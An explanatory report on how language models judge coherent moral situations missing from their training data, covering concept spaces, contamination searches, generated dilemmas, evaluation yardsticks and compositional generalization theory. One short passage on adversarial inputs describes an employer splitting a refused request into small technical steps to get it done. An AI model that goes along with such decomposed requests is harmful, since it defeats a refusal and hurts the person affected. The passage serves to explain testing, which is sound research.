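# How language models judge plausible moral situations that are missing from their training data

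## Concept spaces, training data and moral judgment by language models

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a passage will continue, one piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Almost a billion people used general-purpose AI systems in their daily lives by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Some of their questions are moral, such as whether to report a colleague or whether a parent may read a teenager's messages. The model's judgment, called a *verdict* here, may be a choice between options, a rating, or a label such as "wrong".

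Language models learn to make moral judgments from text and from feedback on their answers, and neither covers everything a person might sensibly ask about. A *coherent situation* is one that is meaningful and could occur, however unusual. For example, an employer deleting the memory log of an employee's brain implant is a coherent situation, though perhaps nobody has ever written about one. A model will still give a verdict on it, and if the training data contain nothing similar, that verdict depends on how the model generalizes.

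### How a model comes to give moral verdicts

Developers train a model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model receives the opening of a document (a news article, a novel, a forum thread) and predicts what comes next. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. Predicting well requires a lot of moral information, even though nobody teaches the model ethics at this stage. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them wants and what David might do about it.

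Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. *Post-training* then shapes how the model answers and acts. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes two common methods: supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's rankings of several answers. Developers also put their moral views in writing. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a new "constitution" for the model in January 2026. Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later versions on the results.

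Much of the ability to tell right from wrong seems to be in place before post-training begins. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) got moral labels from base models without using any human labels. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model's own predictions. On two standard collections of moral judgments, these labels were more accurate than those from ordinary prompting of base models or chatbots. Models trained on these labels did at least as well as models trained on human labels.

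In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) took more than 26,000 English answers to moral questions from OLMo-2, a model with public training data, and searched that data for matching phrases. Of the documents that matched, 96.4 per cent came from pre-training and 2.8 per cent from post-training. Only about 3.1 per cent of the answers' text overlapped word for word with the matches. The high pre-training share is limited evidence of where the verdicts came from, because pre-training text is so much more plentiful that most matches would fall there anyway, and a shared phrase does not prove that a document caused a verdict. The low overlap is more informative because it makes plain copying an unlikely explanation for most of these answers, though a model that paraphrased a familiar discussion would also show little overlap.

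### A space of situations

To identify which situations are missing from the training data, we need a way to list situations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) provides one. Given *k* concepts, each with several possible values, the *concept space* is the set of all situations formed by choosing one value for each concept. It is the product C₁ × C₂ × … × C_k, where Cᵢ is the set of values for the *i*-th concept. If every concept has *n* possible values, the space contains n^k cells, one for each situation.

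A parent, employer or doctor might read, edit or delete a diary, a set of phone messages or the memory log of a brain implant that belongs to their child, employee or patient. Three options each for actor, action and object give 27 combinations, or cells. Some are common in text. Parents who read diaries appear in novels, advice columns and family memoirs, and employers who delete messages from a returned work phone appear in company policies. Other cells are probably empty, such as the employer who deletes an implant's log and the doctor who edits one.

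The *training support* is the set of combinations that occur in the training data. A *populated region* is a part of the space with many examples, and an *unpopulated region* is a part with no close examples. The implant cells are probably empty, but only a search of the data can establish this, and most developers do not publish their data.

The idea of a concept space resembles an older one in cognitive science, the conceptual space. *A Comprehensive Implementation of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) formalizes a conceptual space as the product of "quality dimensions" such as temperature, weight and pitch. The nearer two things are in the space, the more similar they are. Verheyen and Peterson (2020) applied this to ethics in *Can we use conceptual spaces to model moral principles?* Participants rated how similar pairs of moral cases were, and the researchers turned the ratings into a map. People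 tended to apply the same moral principle to cases they had rated as similar, though individuals differed noticeably. So moral cases seem to have something like a geometry for people. The grid of 27 cells is cruder because it lists what can vary but doesn't specify which cells are near each other.

*Compositional generalization* is correct behaviour on new combinations of concepts that were each seen in training. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) reduces it to a problem with two factors. The training data contain a baseline, a change in one factor and a change in the other, and the model has to handle both changes together correctly. In the grid of 27, the parent who reads a diary and the six cells that differ from it in one respect already contain every actor, act and record. Training on these seven cells would be enough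 to get the other twenty right, provided that the data and the model meet some demanding conditions.

A model can also fail to combine the concepts it has learned and treat a new case as a familiar one. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues trained small image generators on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. Early in training, the models tended to produce something like one of the trained kinds. With more training, they produced small blue circles. These were toy pictures, not moral cases, but the same two outcomes are possible when a language model judges the case of the employer and the implant. It might combine what it has learned about employers, deletion and memory, or it might treat the case as another wiped work phone and find little wrong.

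Recombination is difficult because the moral value of a combination often differs from the sum of its parts' separate contributions. This difference is the *interaction*. Suppose that wrongs get negative scores, and that a parent who reads a diary scores −4, a doctor who reads a diary −6, and a parent who reads an implant's log −7. Changing the parent to a doctor lowers the score by 2, and changing the diary to a log lowers it by 3, so adding both changes to −4 gives −9 for a doctor who reads an implant's log. But reading the log may be routine care, with a score of 0. The interaction is then +9, which could not be predicted from the other three scores. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) similarly criticizes theories of image generation that let concepts combine only by adding up their pixel values.

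### Why most cells stay empty

Twenty-seven cells are few enough to fill by hand, but each further concept multiplies the number. The verdict also depends on whether the owner consented, how old they are, what the actor hopes to find, who else would be harmed and whether the act can be undone. Ten concepts with ten values each give ten billion cells.

To train Olmo 3, an openly documented model, the Allen Institute for AI started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion after removing junk and duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the final pre-training mix contains 3.87 billion documents from all sources. If each document described exactly one of the ten billion situations, with no repeats, more than 60 per cent of the situations would still be missing from the data.

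A single novel can contain hundreds of situations, so documents are not quite the right unit. A stricter count uses tokens, the words and pieces of words into which a model splits text. The Olmo 3 mix has 5.93 trillion of them. Spread evenly over the space, they would leave this much text for each cell:

| Concepts, with ten values each | Cells | Tokens per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 5.9 billion |
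| 6 | 1 million | 5.9 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | 593 |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 5.9 |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion | 0.006 |

With ten concepts, the data would have room for a short paragraph about every situation if it contained nothing else. With twelve, it would have room for about six tokens per situation, too few even to state the situation's twelve features. Real text is also distributed very unevenly. The same popular situations are described repeatedly, and much of the text is computer code or science.

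More data would not change this much. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that most large models draw from, holds over 300 billion pages and adds three to five billion each month. At five billion a month, the archive would take 45 years to grow tenfold, and adding a single concept with ten values would increase the number of cells by the same factor. Some cells can be excluded because they are incoherent (a dead owner cannot object today), but even if 99 in 100 were, two more ten-valued concepts would bring the number of coherent cells back to the original total.

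The count shows that developers could not cover every case by collecting more examples. It does not show which cells are empty or that a model will fail in them.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

An input can be unfamiliar in several ways. The case of the employer who deletes a brain implant's log is an *unseen combination* of known concepts, because text exists about employers, deletion and brain implants separately, but not about all three together.

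A case can also lie *between known cases* that differ by degree. Suppose the training data include examples of parents who glance at the notifications on a child's phone and parents who read every message. A parent who receives an automatic one-paragraph summary of each week's messages falls somewhere in between, and the data may not show at what point monitoring becomes intrusive.

Other cases bring in a *new concept*. The web text behind Olmo 3 ends on 31 December 2024, so it contains nothing about a practice invented and named in 2026. For example, a service with a new brand name might merge two people's implant logs into one shared record. If a user asks whether one partner may delete the record after a separation, the model has no value on its existing axes that represents the service. The line between a new concept and a new combination is not sharp, because a user who explains the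 service in ordinary words describes much of the new concept in terms of old ones.

An *adversarial input* is one that somebody designed to make a model fail, and its subject may be entirely familiar. For example, an employer whose request to delete the log was refused might split the task into small technical requests, none of which mentions an employee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps.

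Tests against attackers therefore provide little evidence about the other three kinds of situation, which arise without an attacker when people describe their own lives. A message that mentions a stepfather, a shared tablet, a court order and a sixteen-year-old combines four concepts before the user asks a question. New products and jobs keep adding values to the axes. Developers knowingly rely on generalization in these situations. Anthropic wants its models to exercise good judgment in "a wide range of novel situations", and in its constitution it generally prefers judgment to strict rules, partly because "Rules often fail to anticipate every situation". In the same passage, Anthropic acknowledges that judgment is harder to predict and evaluate.

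### Embeddings, activations and linear probes

Researchers can examine a model's internal state as well as its answers. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a series of layers then updates based on the surrounding words. An *activation* is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one layer while it processes a text. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, such as a description of a case. Texts with related content tend to have similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings roughly measures how similar two cases are.

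A *linear probe* estimates a property from an activation. It multiplies each number in the activation, h₁, h₂, …, by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant b: s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples so that, for example, wrong acts get high scores and harmless acts get low ones. They can then score activations from cases not used in the fitting.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used a simple version of this method. For each of five moral concerns, such as care and fairness, they averaged a model's activations over short scenarios about that concern and subtracted the average over contrasting scenarios. They used the difference as the weights to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by hand. In all seven base models, posts about each of the five concerns scored differently from a baseline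 of mere breaches of convention, which fits the other evidence that moral distinctions arise in pre-training. However, the separation was modest in places. They report only that the score ranks a pair of posts correctly more than 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Post-training sharpened the care distinction in Llama-3.1-8B and blurred all five distinctions in Qwen2.5-7B.

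A probe may also respond to properties other than the one it is meant to detect. *Value Entanglement* (2026) tested three model families on sentences that varied in moral quality and in either grammar or price. The direction that tracked moral goodness also partly tracked good grammar and economic worth, both before and after post-training. This mixture can go unnoticed on familiar examples, but clumsy prose might raise the wrongness score of an unusual case.

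### Values as functions

In ethics, a value is a standard that guides action, not a position on an axis. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) restates a definition from an earlier evaluation method by Liu that makes this measurable. Let *d* be the description of a scenario and A = {a₁, a₂} the two actions open to the agent. A *value* is a function V that takes *d* and A and returns one of the two actions, so V(d, A) ∈ A.

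Two values conflict in a scenario when they support different actions. Suppose an employee's implant log may show who caused an accident at work. Reading the log would serve safety, but leaving it alone would protect privacy. The model's choice shows which value it follows in that scenario. This is better evidence than a general statement that it respects privacy, which is easy to make when no other value conflicts with privacy.

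A function of this kind has an output for every cell of the concept space, but training shows the desired output for only some of them. If the only choices are to carry out the act or decline, and training settles the seven earlier cells that together include every actor, act and record, each of the other twenty cells can still have either output. This leaves 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different functions that agree perfectly with the training data, and they differ on whether to delete the employee's memory log on request. Which function a model learns depends on how it represents the cases and on what its training favours where there are no examples.

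## Building a test: showing that a case is new and deciding what a good answer is

To test how a model judges moral situations missing from its training data, a researcher needs a case that is really missing and a way to score the answer. An ordinary *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, guarantees neither. The model may have trained on web pages that contain the questions, and nobody can write an undisputed answer key for a situation that people have barely discussed.

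### Searching for the words of a case

The most direct way to check that a case is new is to search the training data for its wording. This requires published data and a fast index. Infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections, builds its index by alphabetically sorting all the *suffixes* of a collection, where a suffix is the text from a given position to the end. Suffixes that start with the same phrase form one block in the sorted list, just as words that start with "impl" are together in a dictionary. The length of the block is the number of times the phrase occurs.

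*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to trace a model's answers back to its training data. For the largest OLMo-2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, from pre-training through post-training. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the most distinctive ones, at a rate of one for every twenty tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes four and a half seconds. Infini-gram accepts any text as a query, so a researcher can search for the description of a test case in the same way.

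A long match in the training data shows that a case's wording is not new, but a failed search shows only that the case does not appear there in those words. Very small changes can make a search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs with renamed variables. The renaming broke longer passages into short fragments that many documents shared, so the true source no longer came first in the results. Changing the names, town and job title in a moral vignette would presumably have the same effect.

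How closely an answer matches the training data also does not indicate whether its verdict is good. When Farid and colleagues traced OLMo-2's moral answers, the correct and incorrect ones overlapped with the training data by almost the same amount. Most of the matching text was in the reasoning rather than the final decision.

### Searching for the content of a case

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for reworded copies of test questions in training data. They call a training text a *semantic duplicate* of a test question if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They computed embeddings for all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a one per cent sample of its pre-training data, retrieved the texts closest to each test question, and had another language model judge which were duplicates.

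They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a set from programming contests. Developers normally remove test questions from their data before training, but the standard methods caught very few of these duplicates:

| Removal method | Share removed, CodeForces | Share removed, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
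| Matching 13 words in a row (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These are programming problems, but the method also applies to moral cases, even though two programs can share an algorithm more exactly than two stories can share a moral question. For the employer who deletes an implant's log, a researcher would retrieve the closest few hundred texts and have readers check whether any includes an employer, a deletion and a record of someone's memory. Checking only the closest text could miss a duplicate. For CodeForces, the top match was a duplicate for 28 per cent of problems, while 76 per cent had a duplicate somewhere in the top hundred matches from the various datasets.

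The same study gives good evidence that MuSR, a set of multi-step reasoning puzzles, was absent from the training data. The closest training texts were not very similar to the puzzles (about 0.4, where 1 means the same direction), and a manual review found nothing resembling them. But the pre-training search covered only 1% of the documents. If the full data held a hundred randomly scattered duplicates, a sample of that size would miss all of them more than a third of the time.

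Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the MuSR puzzles. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not trained on. Training on texts that were only similar to the puzzles barely changed accuracy. So even if a moral case is absent from the training data, a model may have learned its pattern from other cases in the same collection. A thorough search has to look for those cases too.

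### Measuring how empty a region is

Embeddings can also give a graded answer to the question of how new a case is. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of a text *y* as its distance from the closest document *d* in the training data *C*:

novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

Here φ turns a text into its embedding, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The measure was used on model-written text, but it applies equally to a test case.

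One close document is enough to make this number small. Measuring density requires more neighbours, and *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) uses the average distance to the 100 nearest training items. Suppose one obscure short story about an employer deleting an implant's log is at a distance of 0.02 from the case, while the next 99 texts are all at 0.40. The smallest distance is 0.02, so the case does not count as novel by that measure. The average is just under 0.40, which correctly places the case in a thinly populated region. Researchers need the smallest distance to check whether the model could have copied its verdict, but the average is more useful for estimating how much similar material the model was trained on.

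Neither number means much on its own, because a text's length and subject affect how similar it is to other texts. Davydov and colleagues therefore divide each similarity score by the typical score of human writing from outside the training data. A result of 1 means the text resembles the training data about as much as new human writing does. A researcher would need a similar baseline to call an implant case unusual, such as everyday moral cases of the same length that people wrote after the data were collected.

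The harder problem is that an embedding reflects topic and style as well as moral content. "The doctor read the log with the patient's consent" and "The doctor read the log without the patient's consent" differ by one word and should have similar embeddings, though most people would judge them very differently. An ordinary broken promise might appear far from the training data if it is set on an orbital mining station. Embedding distance helps to find candidates, but somebody still has to read them to check that they are morally new.

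### Generating cases from a template

A researcher can also write new cases, and a template makes it possible to write hundreds. An early example for language models is *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024). The template is a small causal diagram with an action, a good outcome and a harm. Three features of the diagram vary:

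- The harm is either a means to the good outcome or a side effect.
- It either depends on what the agent does or would happen anyway.
- The agent either acts or fails to prevent someone else from acting.

Each story has eight versions. GPT-4 filled in the details for 50 stories, making 400 test items. In one item, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, which would take a beloved space away from residents for a while. In another version of the same story, the residents would lose the space anyway because of a city mandate.

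The researchers tested people, GPT-4 and Claude 2 on ten of the stories. All three judged the action less permissible when the harm was a means to an end and when it was avoidable. Whether the agent acted or let the harm happen made no clear difference.

The method's strength is that it controls what changes. If a model's verdict on Noor changes when the mandate is added, the mandate is the reason, since the rest of the story stays the same. But the stories are new mainly in their wording. Philosophers have argued for decades about means, side effects and omissions in cases about runaway trolleys, and closing a park for building work is an ordinary event. A language model filling in a template also tends to choose likely details, which moves the stories towards populated regions. To reach an empty cell, the researcher has to fix the unusual combination (employer, delete, implant log) in advance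 and leave only the background to the generator. Even then, the generator may get the structure wrong. GPT-4 could not reliably tell a means from a side effect, so Fränken and colleagues had to split the work into two stages and supervise the first.

### Rewriting known cases

Another approach is to disguise real dilemmas. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 22,451 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Models have trained on much of this forum, so the researchers worried that the models would reproduce remembered patterns instead of making moral judgments. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post without the forum's typical language and structure. They then asked the same model three times whether the rewritten post seemed to come from the forum, and kept only posts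 for which all three answers were no. This left 1,618 posts, or 7.2 per cent.

The posts date from July to December 2024, after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended, so this result cannot measure how much the model remembered. In the other 92.8 per cent, the model probably recognised the genre, with its weddings, in-laws, roommates and a narrator who wants to know who was right. The filter is therefore useful for removing stories that look typical of the forum, but it does not test whether a case is in the training data.

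A story that passes may still be a familiar combination in new words. One of the posts asks whether the writer was wrong not to pay for a brother's graduate school. A retelling might describe a person who declines to fund a relative's professional training. The actor, the act and the person affected are the same, so the case is still in the same cell. Rewording can show whether a verdict depends on the original words, which is also the purpose of experiments with reworded vignettes, but it moves a case into an unpopulated region only if the rewriter changes one of the concepts.

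The 7.2 per cent of dilemmas that passed the filter are not a random sample of the originals, so results on them may not hold for the rest. Only GPT-4o-mini did the checking, so another model in the study could have recognised a story that GPT-4o-mini missed.

### When the training data are closed

Outsiders who can't see the training data can only presume that a case is missing from it. The case's strangeness or recent date may be a good reason to presume this, but a recent date rules out only that particular text. Older texts in the data may still combine the same concepts.

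MoralChoice, a set of about 1,400 dilemmas, illustrates the difference. According to *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024), a language model generated the dilemmas, and people then filtered and edited them. They were used in a survey in May 2023. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) chose MoralChoice partly because its dilemmas are "novel", unlike trolley and lifeboat cases that people have discussed widely online. This lowers the risk of memorised answers, but the dilemmas had been public for years by then. They are also unlikely to differ much from familiar situations, such as whether to tell a white lie (one of the examples), because a model wrote them from its own training.

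*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models, and found that 66 used fixed datasets, which newer models may have trained on. Snoswell and colleagues welcome the few projects that generate new dilemmas during the test. A model cannot have memorised these exact dilemmas, though the combinations in them may still be familiar.

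### Four yardsticks

If the case of the employer who deletes an implant's log really is absent from the training data, researchers have no established verdict to compare with the model's answer. They can still ask a panel of people, ask experts, or check the answer against the model's other verdicts or against written principles.

A human panel can supply the reference answer. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 52 of the 69 papers compared models with a reference judgment, often from crowd workers. A panel can judge a new case as easily as an old one, but its members have not met the situation before either, so their average judgment reflects first reactions.

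An average also hides disagreement. Russo and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the votes, about 32 per dilemma. They asked each model the same number of times and took the difference between the two shares of "acceptable" verdicts:

Δ = |P_human(acceptable) − P_model(acceptable)|

The best individual models were off by 0.25 on average. The models did well where people mostly agreed, but the difference for the GPT models rose to about 0.34 where opinion was almost evenly split. Some of this increase comes from the measure itself, because a model that always gave the majority's answer would be off by 0.05 when 95 per cent of people agreed and by 0.45 when 55 per cent did. The result is still informative because the models often gave the same answer nearly every time on divisive dilemmas, usually "acceptable". A panel can therefore at least show whether a model treats a divisive new case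 as settled.

Snoswell and colleagues raise the deeper objection that combining reasonable people's judgments can produce an unreasonable result. Suppose three people agree that the employer may delete the log if and only if the company owns it and the deletion is harmless. Ann believes both conditions are met, Ben only the first, and Cara only the second. Each condition then has majority support, yet two of the three conclude that the employer may not delete the log. A model trained to match the majority on each question would contradict itself.

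**Experts.** An expert in medical ethics or employment law may know which facts matter in the implant case, such as whether the employee can remember the deleted events without the device. Experts may well disagree on the verdict but still agree on what a competent answer must address. Snoswell and colleagues therefore suggest dividing a moral justification into steps and comparing the model with experts at each step. This is a good use of experts when no verdict is settled, but they have little time. An expert panel assessed GPT-4 on eight vignettes, the smallest dataset in the survey.

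**The model's other verdicts** can serve as a yardstick without any human verdict on the new case. If two cases are alike in every morally relevant way and a model condemns one and approves the other, it is not applying one standard to both. In the survey, 28 papers checked for consistency of some kind, and Snoswell and colleagues call the results discouraging. The check is easy to run in empty cells, because a researcher can change the employer's name or the brand of the implant and ask again. Passing the check proves much less than failing it, because a model that approved of every act would be consistent. Somebody also has to decide which cases are morally alike, and that may be the point in dispute when the case is new. For example, people may disagree about whether an implant's log is more like a diary or a company phone.

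**Stated principles.** A researcher can give the model a principle and check whether its verdict follows. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) includes 150 examples that test reasoning under five major ethical theories. Under act utilitarianism, which judges an act by its total effect on well-being, a model should ask who gains and who suffers from the deletion. Under Kant's ethics, it should ask whether the employer is using the employee merely as a means. The two theories may lead to opposite verdicts, and a model can reason well under both. This approach is attractive because people who disagree about values can still agree on whether a conclusion follows from a premise. Models did better with some theories than others, and these two were among those they favoured.

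The yardstick works less well for broad principles. "Respect privacy" and "prevent harm" do not settle what to do with the log that may show who caused an accident. A model may also cite a principle it did not use. Nearly half the papers in the survey asked models to justify their verdicts, but none tested whether the justifications were the real basis for them.

For most difficult cases, Snoswell and colleagues would ask whether the model is *reasonable* instead of looking for a single correct answer. A reasonable agent's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, it can support them with adequate reasons, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. This standard suits unfamiliar cases, where it is often easier to rule out bad answers than to pick the best. The difficulty is then in deciding where the acceptable range ends. The survey counts ten papers that looked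 at whether verdicts were reasonable, yet its discussion describes this part of the task as untouched, so there seems to be no accepted method for it.

A model can score too well on any of the four yardsticks if the case description has already picked out the relevant details. Almost every paper in the survey used short scenarios from which the researchers had removed the irrelevant detail. Snoswell and his co-authors compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) is one of the attempts to move beyond such cases.

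### The roadmap for testing moral competence

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. The paper's central distinction is between moral *performance*, which means giving morally appropriate answers, and moral *competence*, which means giving them because of the morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026, the news site of a co-author's university). The difference matters most in unfamiliar cases, because a model can perform well on familiar ones by repeating what people have written.

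A good answer looks the same whether the model reasoned its way to it or imitated its training data, which the roadmap calls the *facsimile problem*. It proposes testing models with cases that are unlikely to be in the data and in which imitation would lead to the wrong answer. The main example in accounts of the paper is a man who donates sperm so that his infertile son and the son's wife can have a child. The child would be the genetic half-sibling of the man who raises it. Nobody has sex with a relative, although the arrangement sounds like incest. According to *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a trade-press article, a model that rejects the arrangement purely as incest is probably matching patterns.

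A pair of cases shows this more clearly than a single case, where a model might object to the donation for good reasons, such as pressure within the family. In the Stanford course slides *Moral evaluations*, Moore and Gottlieb compare two versions. In one, the father insists on sexual intercourse with his son's wife and asks her to hide it. In the other, he donates through a licensed clinic with everyone's consent. The family relationships are the same in both, so a model that condemns both equally, and for the same reason, is ignoring the features that ought to matter.

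The example has two weaknesses as a test of unfamiliar cases. First, its absence from training data is only presumed. Fertility clinics deal with donations between relatives, so medical ethicists have probably discussed them, and publicity around the *Nature* paper has now put the case itself on the web. Second, the example is close to an adversarial input, because its designers picked it for its misleading resemblance to something else. A model could fail because of either the resemblance or the unfamiliarity. Telling these causes apart would take a second case that is just as rare but does not resemble a well-known wrong.

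The roadmap's next problem is that many considerations can bear on one case, and their relevance depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not when it protects a surprise party. Whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. According to UAB Reporter, the proposed tests would substitute a range of such details into each question, some relevant and some not. A competent model should change its verdict when the lie protects a surprise party, but not when only the day changes. The researchers would also vary the wording and format of the questions, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when it was multiple-choice and when it was open-ended. Without this check, the researchers could mistake a change caused by the format for a response to the morally relevant detail.

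This procedure fits a concept space well, since each substitution is a step from one cell to a neighbour. It also works without a settled verdict, because people can agree that consent should matter to the implant case without agreeing on the verdict. But it depends on correctly sorting the details beforehand into those that should matter and those that shouldn't. This is trivial for the day of the week, but deciding whether it should matter that the implant was a gift from the employer may take the same moral judgment that the test is supposed to measure.

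Finally, moral standards vary between cultures and professions. The trade-press article describes a test in which a model reasons under biomedical ethics in one case and under military rules of engagement in another. UAB Reporter is less optimistic. It describes pluralism as a problem that no clever test can solve, and reports that the researchers suggest a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. Switching frameworks on request shows that a model can apply a standard it is given, but most people who ask for moral advice don't name one, so the model also has to choose the standard.

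## When models can handle unseen combinations of known concepts

Whether a model can judge an unseen combination of known concepts depends partly on the model and partly on how the concepts' moral values combine. If the concepts interact, the known cases may not be enough to determine the right judgment of a new one, and then a better model would not help.

### Predicting a fourth cell from three

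Take two actors, a parent and a doctor, and two acts, reading and editing the memory log of a brain implant. The moral value of the cell with actor *i* and act *j* is

v(i, j) = a(i) + b(j) + interaction(i, j)

where a(i) is the actor's contribution and b(j) is the act's. Suppose that three of the four cells have known values (the numbers are invented):

| | Read | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | −1 | −3 |
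| Doctor | +2 | ? |

Without any interaction, changing the parent to a doctor adds 3 for editing, just as it does for reading:

v(doctor, edit) = 2 + (−3) − (−1) = 0

But perhaps the doctor edits the log at the patient's request, as a treatment to soften the record of an assault, and the true value is +3. The interaction is then also +3. A model cannot infer the interaction from the three known cells, because their values are the same whether the fourth is 0, +3 or −50. More text about parents, or about doctors who only read logs, would not help either.

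In the grid of 27 cells, the additive formula has seven free numbers: one for a baseline case and two for each of the three concepts. Seven well-chosen cells are therefore enough to calculate the other twenty. Without additivity, each of those twenty can have its own interaction. With ten concepts of ten values each, the additive formula has 91 free numbers, and there are almost ten billion possible interactions.

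Some interactions disappear when the scale changes. If the true value of doctor–edit were +1, the four scores in order would be −3, −1, +1 and +2. Replacing them with 0, 1, 2 and 3 keeps the order and makes the table additive. With a true value of +3, no such replacement works, because an additive table ranks the two acts in the same order for every actor, and here editing is worse than reading for the parent but better for the doctor. A model that relied on additivity would therefore choose wrongly between the two acts, preferring that the doctor read the log and leave it unchanged.

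### Recognising the parts of a new combination

Before a model can value doctor–edit, it has to recognise that the case involves a doctor and an edit. Two theorems about this step come from research on vision models, which classify images.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) proved in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that very few combinations can be enough to generalize to the rest. They assume that the model's representation of an image is *linearly factored*, meaning that it is the sum of one vector for each concept value, so a red square is u(red) + u(square). If there are two concepts with *n* values each, and the 2*n* vectors together span 2*n* − 1 dimensions, then seeing each value in two combinations is enough to fit a linear classifier that names both concepts correctly in all the remaining combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations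 would be enough to classify the other 80. One combination per value would be too few, because if red occurs only in squares, there is no way to tell which part of the vector stands for red.

That theorem starts from linearly factored representations. In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues argue that a model which handles new combinations reliably must have them. They study a *readout*, a linear classifier fitted on top of a fixed representation, and set three requirements:

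- *Divisibility*: the readout has room for every combination of values.
- *Transferability*: a readout trained on any permitted subset of combinations classifies all the others correctly.
- *Stability*: readouts trained on different permitted subsets give the same probabilities.

When each concept has two values and the model is trained in the usual way (gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss), these requirements mean that the representation must be a sum of one vector per concept. The vectors must also be *orthogonal* across concepts, so the step from red to blue is at right angles to the step from square to circle. Changing the shape then has no effect on the score for colour. The converse also holds under the same conditions.

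The permitted subsets can be very small. One version of the theorem uses a baseline case plus one case for each concept, in which only that concept changes. For two concepts, this makes three cases, arranged like parent–read, parent–edit and doctor–read. The representation can also be small. One hundred vectors can represent all ten billion combinations of ten concepts with ten values each, and the minimum number of dimensions is ten.

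But the assumptions are hard to meet. Uselis and colleagues say that stability may hold only approximately in practice. They also keep the representation fixed and retrain only the readout, whereas developers train the whole model once on one dataset.

More importantly for moral judgment, both theorems are about naming the concepts, and a model that names "doctor" and "edit" correctly may still misjudge what the doctor did. The same geometry can even get in the way. If the activation for a case is u(actor) + u(act), a linear probe with weights *w* and constant *c* gives the score

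s = w·u(actor) + w·u(act) + c

This is the same additive formula, so a probe that scores the three known cells correctly must give doctor–edit a score of 0. The model can reach +3 only with a non-linear step between recognising the concepts and giving the verdict, and neither theorem determines what that step does in an unseen cell.

Real vision models only partly meet even the conditions for recognition. In the 2025 study, networks trained from scratch on three values per concept, with two combinations for each value, were almost perfect on the combinations they had seen. But their accuracy at recognising digits fell by around 78 per cent on unseen combinations of digit and colour. In a related experiment with even fewer combinations, accuracy still fell by 60 to 80 per cent when the networks were trained on four times as many images of the same combinations. Adding more combinations did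 help. Once training covered more than three quarters of the possible combinations, the representations became close to linear, and accuracy on the rest rose above 90 per cent for most datasets.

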